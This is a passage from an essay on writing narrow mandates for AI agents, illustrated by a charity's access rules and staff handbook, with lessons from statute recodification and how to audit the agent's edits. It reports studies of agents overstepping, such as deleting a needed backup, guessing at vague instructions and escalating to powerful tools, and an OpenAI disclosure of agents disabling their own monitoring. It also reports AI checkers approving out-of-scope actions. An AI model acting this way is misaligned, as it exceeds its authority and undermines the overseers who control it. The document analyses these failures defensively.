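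About 26 percent of the AI systems' rewrites changed a program's behaviour, whether the aim was to simplify the program or to speed it up. Dristi and Dwyer had expected simplification to be easier because it usually involves smaller edits. But deciding that something is redundant requires judging what it does, as the Texas revisers found when they cut a word from the Family Code.

These are high error rates, but five of the six models were small by current standards and the sixth, GPT-4o, was already old. The strong models in DELEGATE-52 lost less than 1 percent on average in Python, according to Microsoft. The tasks differ, but the later result suggests that a rerun with current models would find far fewer faults.

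Conventional refactoring tools, which follow fixed rules, have also made mistakes. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) describes earlier work that found 106 bugs in 39 refactoring implementations, and some of those bugs changed a program's behaviour. Programmers kept using such tools, presumably because a known bug in a fixed rule can be avoided or repaired. A language model, by contrast, may handle the same edit correctly one time and wrongly the next.

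More recently, *REFINE* (2026) had models including Gemini 3.1 rewrite code, then inspected the results without running them. Depending on the model, 82 to 90 percent of outputs kept all the features that a combined check looked for. A separate check covered assertions and similar calls, which report an error when some condition doesn't hold, and only 57.1 percent of each model's outputs passed it. The figure may be identical across models partly because of the code samples or the check itself. Still, these calls are easy to mistake for clutter because they do nothing visible until something goes wrong.

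### Tests written by AI

A programmer who distrusts the existing tests could have an AI system write new ones. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) examined how such tests respond when the code changes. Many tests failed after large changes in wording that preserved the program's behaviour, and tests often missed small edits that altered it. Even the tests written by GPT-5 Mini, which held up best, passed only 91 percent of the time after changes that preserved behaviour.

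This is roughly the opposite of what a recodification needs, because the dangerous edit may be the omission of a single phrase, such as "directly to the state". A checker that reacts to the amount of changed text would flag edits throughout a new code and could still miss that omission.

Older tests can also fail even though the program behaves as before. *SemaDiff* (2026) explains that refactoring may rearrange a program's internal parts and break tests written for the old arrangement. Someone then has to decide whether to correct the program or the test.

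### Essays and legal texts

Ordinary prose can't be tested by running it, as code can, and the evidence is less exact. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise the first drafts of essays that people had written and revised in 2021. The models' versions moved further from the originals than the human revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. This happened even when the researchers told the models to make only grammar edits.

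The researchers measured the movement by converting each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. These numbers also reflect tone and vocabulary to some extent, so a large shift doesn't necessarily mean that the essay's argument changed. Laban and colleagues found that such measures were poor at detecting small but serious errors. The experiment is better evidence that models exceed a limit on the type of edit than that they change meaning. An instruction to correct only the grammar is much like Oregon's list of permitted edits, and the models apparently did more than the instruction allowed.

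There appears to be no published test in which an AI system restates a statute or a contract and lawyers then check whether the new text has the same legal effect. Such a test would be expensive, because the lawyers would have to think of the cases in which the two texts might lead to different results.

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can read statutes accurately, which a system must do before it can restate them. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, built a test called LaborBench from a survey of state unemployment insurance law that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent months compiling by hand. Standard systems, which look up relevant passages and answer from them, got 70 percent of the yes-or-no questions right. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) later used the same survey to assess three newer legal research tools. A system that answered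 every question correctly might still be unable to reword the provisions without changing their meaning.

*Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects several mistakes from government trials of AI. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, an AI tool misread the wording and so reported that some regulations went beyond the statute. When the Department of Transportation demonstrated a system for drafting regulations, the system produced a notice that lacked the text of the regulation. A tool for reviewing contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These anecdotes don't give an error rate, but in the first and last cases the tool misread a text it had been given.

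### Finding provisions and rewriting them

The AI tools that governments have used most successfully on their statute books find provisions, and people do the rewriting. Ho and colleagues at Stanford built one such tool, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). They use "code rot" to mean that provisions of a legal code become obsolete or unlawful, or pile up until the code is hard to use. Someone has to list these provisions before they can be removed, and the federal code alone has about 33 million words to search.

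According to Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, STARA first divides a code into separate provisions and attaches the headings, definitions, cross-references and editors' notes that affect each one. A language model then checks every provision against a description the user has written, such as "reports that a department must send to the legislature", and the system organises the matches into a survey. STARA is meant to find every provision that fits, whereas ordinary legal research tools look for the few best answers to a question. *What Is the Law?* reports that STARA's developers validated it against three surveys compiled by people.

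San Francisco's lawyers first tried STARA on counting the city's commissions, a number nobody knew. They had found 113 by hand. STARA found all of those and more than thirty others, and the lawyers reviewed each result. The comparison is fairly convincing because the lawyers already had their own list, although STARA's developers reported it.

They then searched for every report that city departments had to make to legislators. The search found 528 requirements, about forty of which an ordinary ordinance couldn't amend. City lawyers took the remaining 488 to the departments responsible. Some departments had never heard of reports they were supposed to write. Others explained that a requirement that looked obsolete still served a purpose, which no one could have learned from the wording alone. The resulting 362-page ordinance proposed deleting 29 percent of the 488 requirements and modifying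 another 6 percent.

Abolishing a duty to report is a substantive change, even if nobody reads the report, so this was not a recodification. San Francisco openly proposed it as a substantive change. STARA's role was to find the requirements, and the people who used them decided which could go.

The same group has since searched 500 million words of statutes from all fifty states for reporting requirements, commissions and fees. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes some of the results. In California, 30 percent of the continuing reports that the law requires may never have been completed. New York law still requires the state's education board to report on action against "subversive" teachers, under a scheme that the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in 1967. A reviser working under Texas's rules could drop the New York provision as invalid,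 but not the Californian reporting duties, which a court could still enforce even if nobody has ever met them.

Claims about what AI contributed to such projects need care. Ohio credited an AI tool with helping it remove 2.2 million words and about 900 rules from its administrative code. Ho and colleagues found that most of those rules either covered lottery games the state no longer ran or duplicated other rules on horse racing, and that the state's Lottery Commission had helped identify the lottery rules. Virginia cut about a third of its regulatory requirements, but agency staff did nearly all of this by hand over three years, before the AI pilot began. Ho and colleagues are not neutral about rival tools, but the dates and numbers support them here.

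Mistakes in finding provisions usually do less harm than mistakes in rewriting them. If a search misses an obsolete reporting requirement, the law stays as it was and someone can repeal the requirement later. If the search lists a provision by mistake, a lawyer can cross it off. A mistake in rewriting is in the new text, and a legislature may enact it. But the safety of a search depends on what happens to the provisions it misses. Under the repeal clause of the 1874 revision, for example, an overlooked provision could disappear from the law.

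In 2021 California ordered its counties to redact racial covenants, clauses in old property deeds that barred people of particular races from a home. Stanford and Princeton researchers built a system for Santa Clara County that found these clauses and marked them for redaction. In evaluation, it found 99 percent of the covenants, and everything it flagged was a covenant. The redaction itself required no judgement about meaning, because the legislature had already said which words to remove.

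## Writing a narrow mandate for an AI agent

Instructions to AI agents usually leave more to judgement than California's order to redact racial covenants did. A request to reorganise something without changing what it does is often only a sentence long, but carrying it out takes the kind of judgement a statutory reviser uses.

### Two mandates for one task

Suppose a housing charity has sixty written rules about which staff may open which folders. It also has a file server, with settings that administrators entered from those rules over the years. The charity asks an agent to reorganise both without changing who may open what. A hurried manager might write:

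> Tidy up our access rules. Don't change anything important.

A stricter mandate, modelled on those of revisers, could have five clauses:

1. You may renumber rules, group them by folder and correct spelling. You may delete a rule if the remaining rules allow everything it allows. Make no other edits.
2. Everyone must be able to open exactly the same folders after your work as before it, on any date, both under the written rules and on the server. Where the rules and the server already disagree, change neither and report it.
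3. If a rule has two reasonable readings that would let different people open a folder, keep its wording and its current setting, and report both readings.
4. If a rule looks mistaken or dangerous, leave it as it is and report it. Tell the security officer the same day if it may expose personal information.
5. Until 30 September, the old rules govern wherever the two versions differ. After that, the new rules govern.

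Some of the sixty rules are awkward. Rules 3 and 11 both let finance staff open the payroll folder, and rule 11 also lets auditors open it. Rule 14 lets "temporary staff and volunteers with a signed agreement" open client files, but it is unclear whether temporary staff need an agreement too. The server currently lets them in without one. Rule 22 lets reception staff open the safeguarding folder, which holds records about people at risk of abuse, although every other rule on that folder names only social workers.

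| Rule | Under the weak mandate | Under the strict mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate (3 and 11) | The agent probably deletes rule 3, which is harmless, but if it deletes rule 11 the auditors lose access | The agent may delete only rule 3 |
| Ambiguous (14) | The agent may rewrite the rule so that everyone needs an agreement, which locks out some temporary staff | The wording and the setting stay, and the charity receives both readings |
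| Apparent mistake (22) | The agent may remove reception's access as an obvious error, or leave it and tell nobody | Reception keeps its access, and the security officer hears about it that day |

A good agent might handle all of these rules well under the weak mandate. But the agent has to decide what counts as "important", so the charity can't predict what it will do. Rule 22 could be correct, since receptionists might use the safeguarding folder to check whether a visitor is barred from the building, but that reason isn't written in the rules.

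Tests show that agents often guess when instructions are unclear. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to clean up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup. The backup held the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of four agent products deleted it.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 instructions for software maintenance, most of them deliberately vague. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the product and model. When they chose the wrong object, it was usually because the instruction was vague about which object to change. Warnings that a mistake could do widespread damage hardly made the agents less willing to act. Because of the deliberate vagueness,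 and because the researchers turned off the prompts that ask a user for approval, these aren't error rates for everyday work.

Similar misreadings happen outside tests. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Newer models may be better at this: OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than its predecessor did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still received some flags for serious misbehaviour, but only about half as many as its predecessor.

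### Permitted edits and a protected effect

Like Oregon's mandate for its editors, an agent's mandate needs both a list of permitted edits and a ban on changing the rules' effect. Suppose the charity's server applies the first rule that matches a request. Clause 1 lets the agent group rules by folder, but Clause 2 forbids any grouping that moves a general refusal above a specific permission, because someone would lose access.

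The words "on any date" matter too. If rule 11 expired on 31 March, rule 3 would look redundant in February, but removing it would cut off finance staff from the payroll folder on 1 April.

There is good evidence that stating the limits helps. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 routine jobs, such as deleting old files and restarting services. The agents attempted 143 actions outside the limits the test's designers had in mind, and 132 of these broke unstated rules. A conscientious human assistant might have made some of the same mistakes.

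The researchers then added to each request a statement naming the environment, the owner and usually the project the agent could touch. In 384 reruns, no agent attempted an action outside those limits. The share of jobs that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for OpenAI's Codex. It rose only to 49 percent for the third agent, Qwen Code, which often left jobs unfinished for other reasons.

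These results show what a perfect statement of limits can do, because the researchers took the statements from the test's answer key. A manager has to write the limits without one and will forget something. The effect can also be much smaller. Qu and colleagues compared requests with and without a passage stating what the user consented to. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing the passage raised the rate of overstepping from 4 to 16 percent for Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6. With another model, GLM-4.6, the increase was 17 percentage points on those scenarios but less than 3 in a larger set that also varied other features.

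Clause 1 ends with "Make no other edits" to cover whatever the manager forgot. This also bars the agent from making harmless improvements, even easy ones like fixing a clumsy sentence. Writing the list also takes thought, and for a small job that may take longer than the job itself.

A list of permitted operations can also be too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to use a payment tool. The agent can pay anyone unless something also limits the recipient. Permission to "delete a rule" would be just as broad without the condition that the remaining rules allow everything the deleted one allowed.

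Access rules have an advantage over statutes because software can sometimes check every possible case. *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, presents a tool for rules written in a language called Cedar. The tool translates the old and new rules into mathematical formulas, and a solver determines whether they allow exactly the same requests. A computer can therefore prove whether a change to such rules is substantive under the outcome test.

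In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service has one long rule. People may view a photo if they own it, or if it is an image file that isn't private. A developer splits this into three shorter rules:

- owners may view their photos
- anyone may view image files
- nobody may view private files

The new version is easier to read and looks equivalent, but its last rule locks owners out of their own private photos, because in Cedar a refusal overrides a permission. The tool reported that the new rules were less permissive than the old one. The developer could fix them by deleting the refusal and adding "unless the file is private" to the second rule.

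The same tool can find permissions that another rule makes redundant, so it would flag rule 3. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) mentions a similar tool, Margrave, which works out the effect of changes to rules written in a different policy language. Neither tool can check the charity's rules in ordinary English, and someone who translates them into Cedar may make the same mistakes as a reviser.

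### Rules with two readings

Revisers in Texas carry an ambiguity into the new code if resolving it might change the law. Clause 3 applies the same reasoning to rule 14. Deciding whether temporary staff need a signed agreement means deciding who sees client files, and the charity asked for a reorganisation that did not change those decisions.

Software can't leave a rule ambiguous, because the server must either open a client file or refuse when a temporary worker without an agreement clicks on it. Clause 3 therefore treats the rule's wording and the server setting separately and keeps both. The setting shows how an administrator once read the rule, but it doesn't prove that the charity chose that reading. If nobody had ever entered a setting for rule 14, there would be nothing on the server to preserve, and the agent would have to ask.

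An agent could also find two meanings in almost any sentence and send the charity sixty questions. To prevent this, clause 3 applies only when the two readings would let different people open a folder. The agent can name the people who would lose access under the stricter reading. Identifying them is much easier than in law, because the charity has a list of its staff and folders. But a reading that affects nobody today may affect the next temporary worker the charity hires.

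The drawback is that a manager who wanted clear rules gets rule 14 back unchanged, with a question attached. But the agent can finish the other rules in the meantime, since the clause tells it to keep the ambiguous one and move on. Many of the agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted on a guess when the instruction didn't identify the object, and their instructions didn't include this alternative.

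### Problems outside the task

The Texas Legislative Council tells reviewers of its drafts that its staff's authority "does not include improving the substance of the current law". Someone who notices what looks like a defect often can't tell from the text whether it really is one, as with reception's access to the safeguarding folder.

Researchers who automate the writing of access rules have met the same problem. *Reparo* (2026) describes a system that generates these rules from a program's code, comments and documentation. Its developers couldn't directly measure whether the rules matched what the program's owners intended, because they had no explicit record of the intended access and the existing rules might contain errors. They approximated that intent with test cases written by other AI models. An agent that compares rule 22 with the neighbouring rules is also approximating intent,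 on a smaller scale.

A critic could reply that clause 4 requires the agent to leave a dangerous rule in force after noticing it. If rule 22 is a mistake, receptionists can read records of abuse until somebody acts. Preserving old behaviour doesn't make it safe. *Agenra* (2026), which checks revisions to the permissions of AI agents, found four changed policies that met its condition for preserving the old behaviour but still allowed harmful sequences of actions.

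The same-day report is a partial answer, because the security officer can withdraw the access in a few minutes. Some organisations may also want the agent to close the most dangerous gaps immediately, such as a client folder that anyone on the internet can open. They should add that specific edit to clause 1 with its own conditions. A general instruction to fix anything dangerous would again leave the agent to decide what is important.

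Reports also use up people's attention, and asking for a decision is a weak safeguard if the person always agrees. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

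Overall, this group blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 percent for people who decided on each action separately. Yan did not test a list of problems that someone reads after the work is done, which is mostly what clause 4 requires. Such a list at least doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but the result is a reason to keep it short and send it to someone whose job includes answering it.

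### Old rules or new rules

Courts have split over whether the old or the new wording governs after a faulty recodification. Clause 5 settles this before anyone finds an error. A sentence such as "we intend no change in access" isn't enough, because it leaves open what happens if access changes anyway, and some courts have given such disclaimers little weight against clear wording.

The clause matters to the people who run the server, although the server applies its settings regardless. If the agent accidentally drops "and auditors" from rule 11 and an auditor complains in August, an administrator can restore the access at once because the old rules still govern. If the auditor complains in October, someone with authority over payroll has to grant the access again.

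The Texas Supreme Court's objection to reviving repealed law applies here too. Until 30 September, nobody can fully rely on the new rules, and a careful administrator has to check both versions. After that date, any undiscovered mistake becomes the rule. The length of the period should depend on how often people use the folders. Someone will probably notice mistakes about client files within days, but if the auditors visit only in November, the charity should choose a later date.

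Some organisations might prefer the stricter version to govern during this period, because restoring the old rules can't undo someone having read a confidential record, while a person who has wrongly lost access can usually get it back with a phone call. This protects the records better, but every accidental restriction takes effect until somebody complains.

### What the agent's permissions have to do

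The five clauses work only if the agent follows them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues gave 11 models a choice between limited tools and more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30 percent of cases. Three, including GPT-5.2, did so in less than 10 percent.

Temporary errors made this worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at the start in 5 of 544 scenarios, but switched to one in another 13 after trying one limited tool and in 35 more after trying two. Written instructions to prefer limited tools and to retry them before switching helped the three small models the researchers tested them on, but the effect weakened after failed attempts. An agent that meets an error while reorganising the charity's rules might likewise turn to an administrator account that it doesn't need.

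The charity can prevent that by not giving the agent access to the account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have the same access to every tool whether or not the task needs it. A developer sets the permissions for ordinary software, but an agent's permissions may be left to its user, who may know little about security.

For this task, the agent needs to read the rules and settings and edit copies of both. It doesn't need to open the folders or change the live server. An administrator can apply the new settings after approving them.

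| What the charity wants | What secures it |
|---|---|
| The agent never reads client files | Permissions: the agent has no access to the folders' contents |
| Nobody's access changes before approval | Permissions: the agent edits copies only |
| The agent cannot switch off the server's log | Permissions: only an administrator controls the log |
| Rule 14 keeps its wording | Instructions: permission to edit the copy covers good and bad edits alike |
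| The security officer hears about rule 22 | Instructions: no permission can make the agent notice a problem |

Permissions can be much finer than access or no access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits on which tools the agent can see, when it may use them, what it may use them on and how much data they return. Any helper agents should also get only the authority their part of the task requires. Each limit can block legitimate work, annoy users or slow the agent down, and researchers have not agreed on how to weigh these drawbacks against the attacks the limits prevent.

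The software around a model can matter more than the model. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code with its approval checks off and in OpenHands, a product that asks before continuing. The model overstepped in 27.7 percent of scenarios in Claude Code and 1.1 percent in OpenHands. Asking first doesn't seem to have hindered the work, since OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks across the three models tested in both.

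Some products use a second AI model to approve or block each action, which is more flexible than a fixed permission but less certain. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that such checkers approved 8 to 26 percent of the actions outside the agent's limits, even when the request stated those limits. In one run, the checker in Codex rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually because it judged them small or reversible, which is close to deciding that a change isn't important.

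OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that when a monitor runs alongside an agent, an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the request doesn't undo the action. If the charity can't tolerate an action happening even once, it has to make that action impossible beforehand.

### Discretion with reasons

Legislatures also give some delegates much more discretion. Congress creates expert agencies, for example to regulate air pollution, and lets them choose among many possible rules. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) proposes administrative law, the law that governs these agencies, as a guide to delegating AI governance decisions to AI systems.

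Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The agency then makes its decision, states its true reasons and keeps a record of the evidence. A court checks that the agency considered the record and gave reasons, even if the judges can't tell whether the decision was the best one.

The charity could write a mandate of this kind: "Reduce unnecessary access to sensitive folders without stopping anyone from doing their job. Give a reason for each change, based on the log of who opened what." The agent might then withdraw reception's access to the safeguarding folder because nobody at reception had opened it for two years. A manager would check the log and consider whether the reason made sense. They could accept the change even if they would have decided differently. Under the strict mandate, the same change would be a failure no matter how good the reason was.

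This approach depends on reasons that a reviewer can test. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any choice, so the manager needs the log as well as the explanation. Caputo is more hopeful and suggests that techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning could eventually give a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies.

Giving reasons and keeping records also take a lot of work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a recent revision of the federal standard for fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. The charity's process would be far smaller, but a manager who has to review the agent's reasons for every folder may save little time by using it.

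In *Loper Bright* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. Similarly, under both kinds of mandate, an AI agent shouldn't have the final say on what its mandate covers, however much discretion it has over folders, because a generous reading would loosen every other limit.

The revision model suits tasks where success means preserving existing behaviour that other people depend on, such as reorganising access rules, moving accounts to a new format, or restructuring old software. In these tasks, even a reasonable change to that behaviour is a mistake, and the people it harms may not find out for months.

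The administrative model suits tasks where the principal can describe a goal but not the correct result, and can reverse a poor choice. One of Caputo's examples is dividing a limited safety-testing budget among AI systems, with human approval for large shifts. Choosing which old project folders to archive would also fit, if the charity can restore them.

Many requests call for both reorganising rules and changing their substance. A manager who asks for tidier access rules probably also wants fewer people to have access they don't need. California reorganised its weapons statutes first and considered the list of defects afterwards, under new authority. The charity can likewise have the agent reorganise the rules under the strict mandate, then give it a second task, with discretion, to recommend what to do about rules 14 and 22. Nobody then has to search sixty renumbered rules to find out whether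 someone has lost access.

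## Auditing the agent's work and deciding what happens when it oversteps

Even with a strict mandate, someone has to check whether the agent kept to it, and the charity needs a rule for mistakes the check misses. Suppose the charity now asks the agent to restate its staff handbook without changing anyone's entitlements. The agent makes 1,000 edits, and five of them change what somebody can claim.

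### A log that accounts for every rule

The Texas Legislative Council prints the old law under the new and explains anything of substance that it left out. The agent can keep a similar log, with a row for every old rule and every new one.

| Old rule | New rule | What the agent did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: £500 a year for training | 4.2 | Reworded the rule | "Plainer wording" |
| 31: extra leave after ten years | 5.1 | Cut the word "continuous" | "'Service' already means continuous service" |
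| 40: claiming expenses by fax | None | Omitted the rule | "The charity has no fax machine" |
| None | 1.3: definition of "staff" | Added a rule | "Replaces a list repeated in six rules" |

A simple program can check that every old rule and every new rule has a row. It can also print the exact words that changed, which the agent's description may leave out. Here, the old training rule gave the money to "full-time staff" and the new one gives it to "staff". An auditor who relied on the agent's description, "plainer wording", would not know that part-time staff had gained £500 a year.

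The reason for the leave rule is more helpful because an auditor can test it. If the handbook defines service as continuous, the cut changes nothing. If it doesn't, an employee who worked for six years, left for two and came back for four may now have a claim to extra leave. An auditor can use the reason, like a reviser's note, to decide what to check, but not as proof that the rule's meaning is unchanged.

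Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, makes a similar point about business deals. An agent will confidently explain a transaction, but in a dispute people need to know who authorised it, within what limits, and what happened. The explanation may also persuade better than it informs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. A one-line reason in a log could easily contain the same kind of error.

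Caputo notes that US agencies may not make up plausible reasons for a decision afterwards. The charity can't be sure of a model's true reasons, but it can have the agent write down its reason at the time of each edit, so that the agent can't tailor the reason to a later complaint. Separate software can record the edit.

### Trying both versions on the same cases

A more direct check is to have two people answer the same questions, one from the old handbook and the other, who hasn't seen it, from the new one. Under the old handbook, a part-time employee can't claim training money, but under the new one they can. The employee with the two-year gap gets no extra leave under the old handbook, but the second person may well find the new rule unclear. Both edits are therefore substantive under the outcome test.

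Past claims are convenient test cases because the charity has already decided them, but many of them probably involve the same few situations. In the experiments on rewritten software, larger sets of tests caught hardly any more faults. The auditor should therefore also go through the deleted words and invent, for each one, a person whose claim depends on it, as the part-time employee's claim depends on "full-time".

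Another AI system could answer thousands of such cases in a night. The agent that rewrote the handbook shouldn't do this, because it may repeat the misreading that caused the mistake.

### What reviewers catch

An independent reviewer helps only if they notice mistakes, and recent experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39 percent. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases.

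Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so slower reading might not have caught the remaining defects. Participants' confidence did not distinguish good reviews from bad ones, so a manager who wants to know whether someone reviewed a document properly may learn more from how long the review took than from how confident the reviewer feels.

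Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. These counts are small, and the participants were doing exercises. Someone responsible for a real handbook might take more care.

Experienced reviewers miss many errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which short training courses helped only modestly. A better interface may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

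AI reviewers did better in a similar test, although they were weak on omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, such as removing a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Newer models would probably catch more. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and somebody would have had to sort through GPT-5.5's 512 comments.

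Those systems saw only the edited papers. But Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models had both the original and the shortened document and were still bad at identifying what was missing. The charity shouldn't rely on a model to find deletions when ordinary comparison software can list every deleted word. The reviewer can then judge whether each deletion matters.

In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while adding different models turned up many. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared Claude agents with human reviewers on 72 data-analysis projects and found that they mostly caught different problems. The agents were good at catching technical mistakes, and the people were better at interpreting results and applying knowledge of the subject. For the handbook, this suggests using both a second model from another developer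 and a person who handles staff claims. Neither one's judgment should automatically be treated as final. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an agent and a human auditor agreed on 86 percent of the 340 statistical claims they both checked, and that a third check of the rest found that both had made errors.

### How many edits to check

If nobody has time to read all 1,000 edits, the charity could check a random sample. The chance that a sample of 100 misses all five substantive edits is

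900/1000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996 ≈ 0.59.

Each fraction is the chance that one more substantive edit falls outside the sample, given that the previous ones did. The sample therefore includes at least one of the five about 41 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of finding at least one substantive edit, first for a reviewer who recognises all of them and then for one who recognises 40 percent, roughly the success rate in the coding study.

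| Edits checked | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who recognises 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% |
| 100 | 41% | 18% |
| 200 | 67% | 34% |
| 450 | 95% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 92% |

Even a perfect reviewer would have to check 450 edits to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five mistakes, and would find only about two on average. If the handbook contained only one substantive edit, the reviewer would have to check 950 to have the same chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a few mistakes, though it works well for discovering that an agent makes many.

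Concentrating on risky edits helps. Deletions, definitions and cross-references caused much of the trouble in the statutes, including the missing "immediately", the Texas definition of "person" and the two section numbers in the Social Security Act. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 edits are of these kinds, including four of the five substantive edits. A perfect reviewer who checks 100 of those 200 at random has about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of the four, and will find all four by checking all 200.

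The fifth mistake could be in any of the other 800 edits. The 1874 change to "honorably discharged" was an ordinary paraphrase that nobody would have listed as risky. The auditor should therefore keep some time to check a random sample of those 800. If the sample contains a mistake, the auditor should check every edit of the same kind.

The auditor should also sample individual edits from across the handbook, because an agent's mistakes may cluster, as they did in the test by Laban and colleagues. Suppose the handbook has ten chapters with 100 edits each, and all five mistakes are in one chapter. An auditor who checks one whole chapter has a 10 percent chance of picking the right one, but one who checks 100 edits chosen at random from the whole handbook has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.

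### Approval by someone who hasn't read the changes

Reading the whole log of 1,000 edits takes 50 hours at three minutes each, so a manager who receives it in the morning and approves it by lunch can't have read it all. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how institutions respond when they receive more work than their reviewers can handle. They keep issuing approvals and seem to be working normally, but reviewers pass some items in batches with little or no examination. Congress has approved whole titles of the federal code with little more scrutiny than that.

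Such an approval is still useful because it makes a particular person answerable for the handbook and sets the date it takes effect. But it is almost no evidence that the handbook is accurate. The log should therefore record which edits someone actually read, so that nobody later assumes from the signature that all 1,000 were checked.

### Which version governs

Some mistakes will get through, so the charity should decide beforehand which text governs when somebody finds one. The courts' disagreements over recodified statutes suggest three possible default rules:

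- The original governs wherever the two versions differ.
- The delivered version governs, whatever the original provided.
- The delivered version governs where its words are clear, and the original settles anything unclear.

The table below applies them to the training rule, from which the agent dropped "full-time". By the fifth year, some part-time staff have taken courses and claimed the money.

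| Default rule | Someone finds the mistake after one day | Someone finds it after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Original governs | Part-time staff have no claim, and nobody has relied on the mistake | Part-time staff never had a claim, so the charity can refuse new claims and might ask for its money back |
| Delivered version governs | Part-time staff can claim until the charity amends the rule | Past payments stand, and the charity can change the rule for the future |
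| Delivered version governs where clear | As above, because "staff" clearly includes part-time staff | As above |

The leave rule shows how the third default differs from the second. "Ten years' service" could mean continuous service, so the original determines its meaning, and the employee with the two-year gap gets no extra leave. The result is the same after one day or five years, even if managers have been granting the leave all along.

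After one day, the original is clearly the better text to follow, because the charity never decided to pay part-time staff and can correct the mistake with an email. After five years, following the original penalises people for trusting the only handbook they had. Following the delivered version protects them, but it also makes any mistake binding as soon as the handbook is delivered.

The compromise based on clear wording spares most readers from looking up the old handbook. But under it, how long a mistake has stood makes no difference, and someone has to decide which wording is clear. An exception for obvious errors, like the one Owen allowed in *Fleming Foods*, would not cover the training rule, because the word "staff" doesn't look like an error.

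Setting a date when the delivered version replaces the original, as the mandate for the access rules does, handles timing better. The charity could also promise not to reclaim money that staff spent in good faith before that date.

Mistakes that take away an entitlement need separate treatment. If the agent had wrongly excluded part-time staff who used to qualify, and the delivered version governed after five years, the charity would keep money because of its own agent's error. The charity could instead agree to pay past claims under whichever version was more generous and correct the rule for the future.

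### Ratification and apparent authority

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with unauthorised acts, but it probably doesn't apply directly to software. According to Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, regards agentic AI as an instrument of those who create and use it, not as anyone's agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus on this. The doctrines are still useful for comparison because they distinguish what a principal has accepted from what outsiders could reasonably believe.

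They also show why it can be hard to say that an agent has overstepped. A human agent has implied authority, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. A person told to tidy a handbook might reasonably think this includes removing an odd restriction. The instruction "Make no other edits" leaves much less room for that argument.

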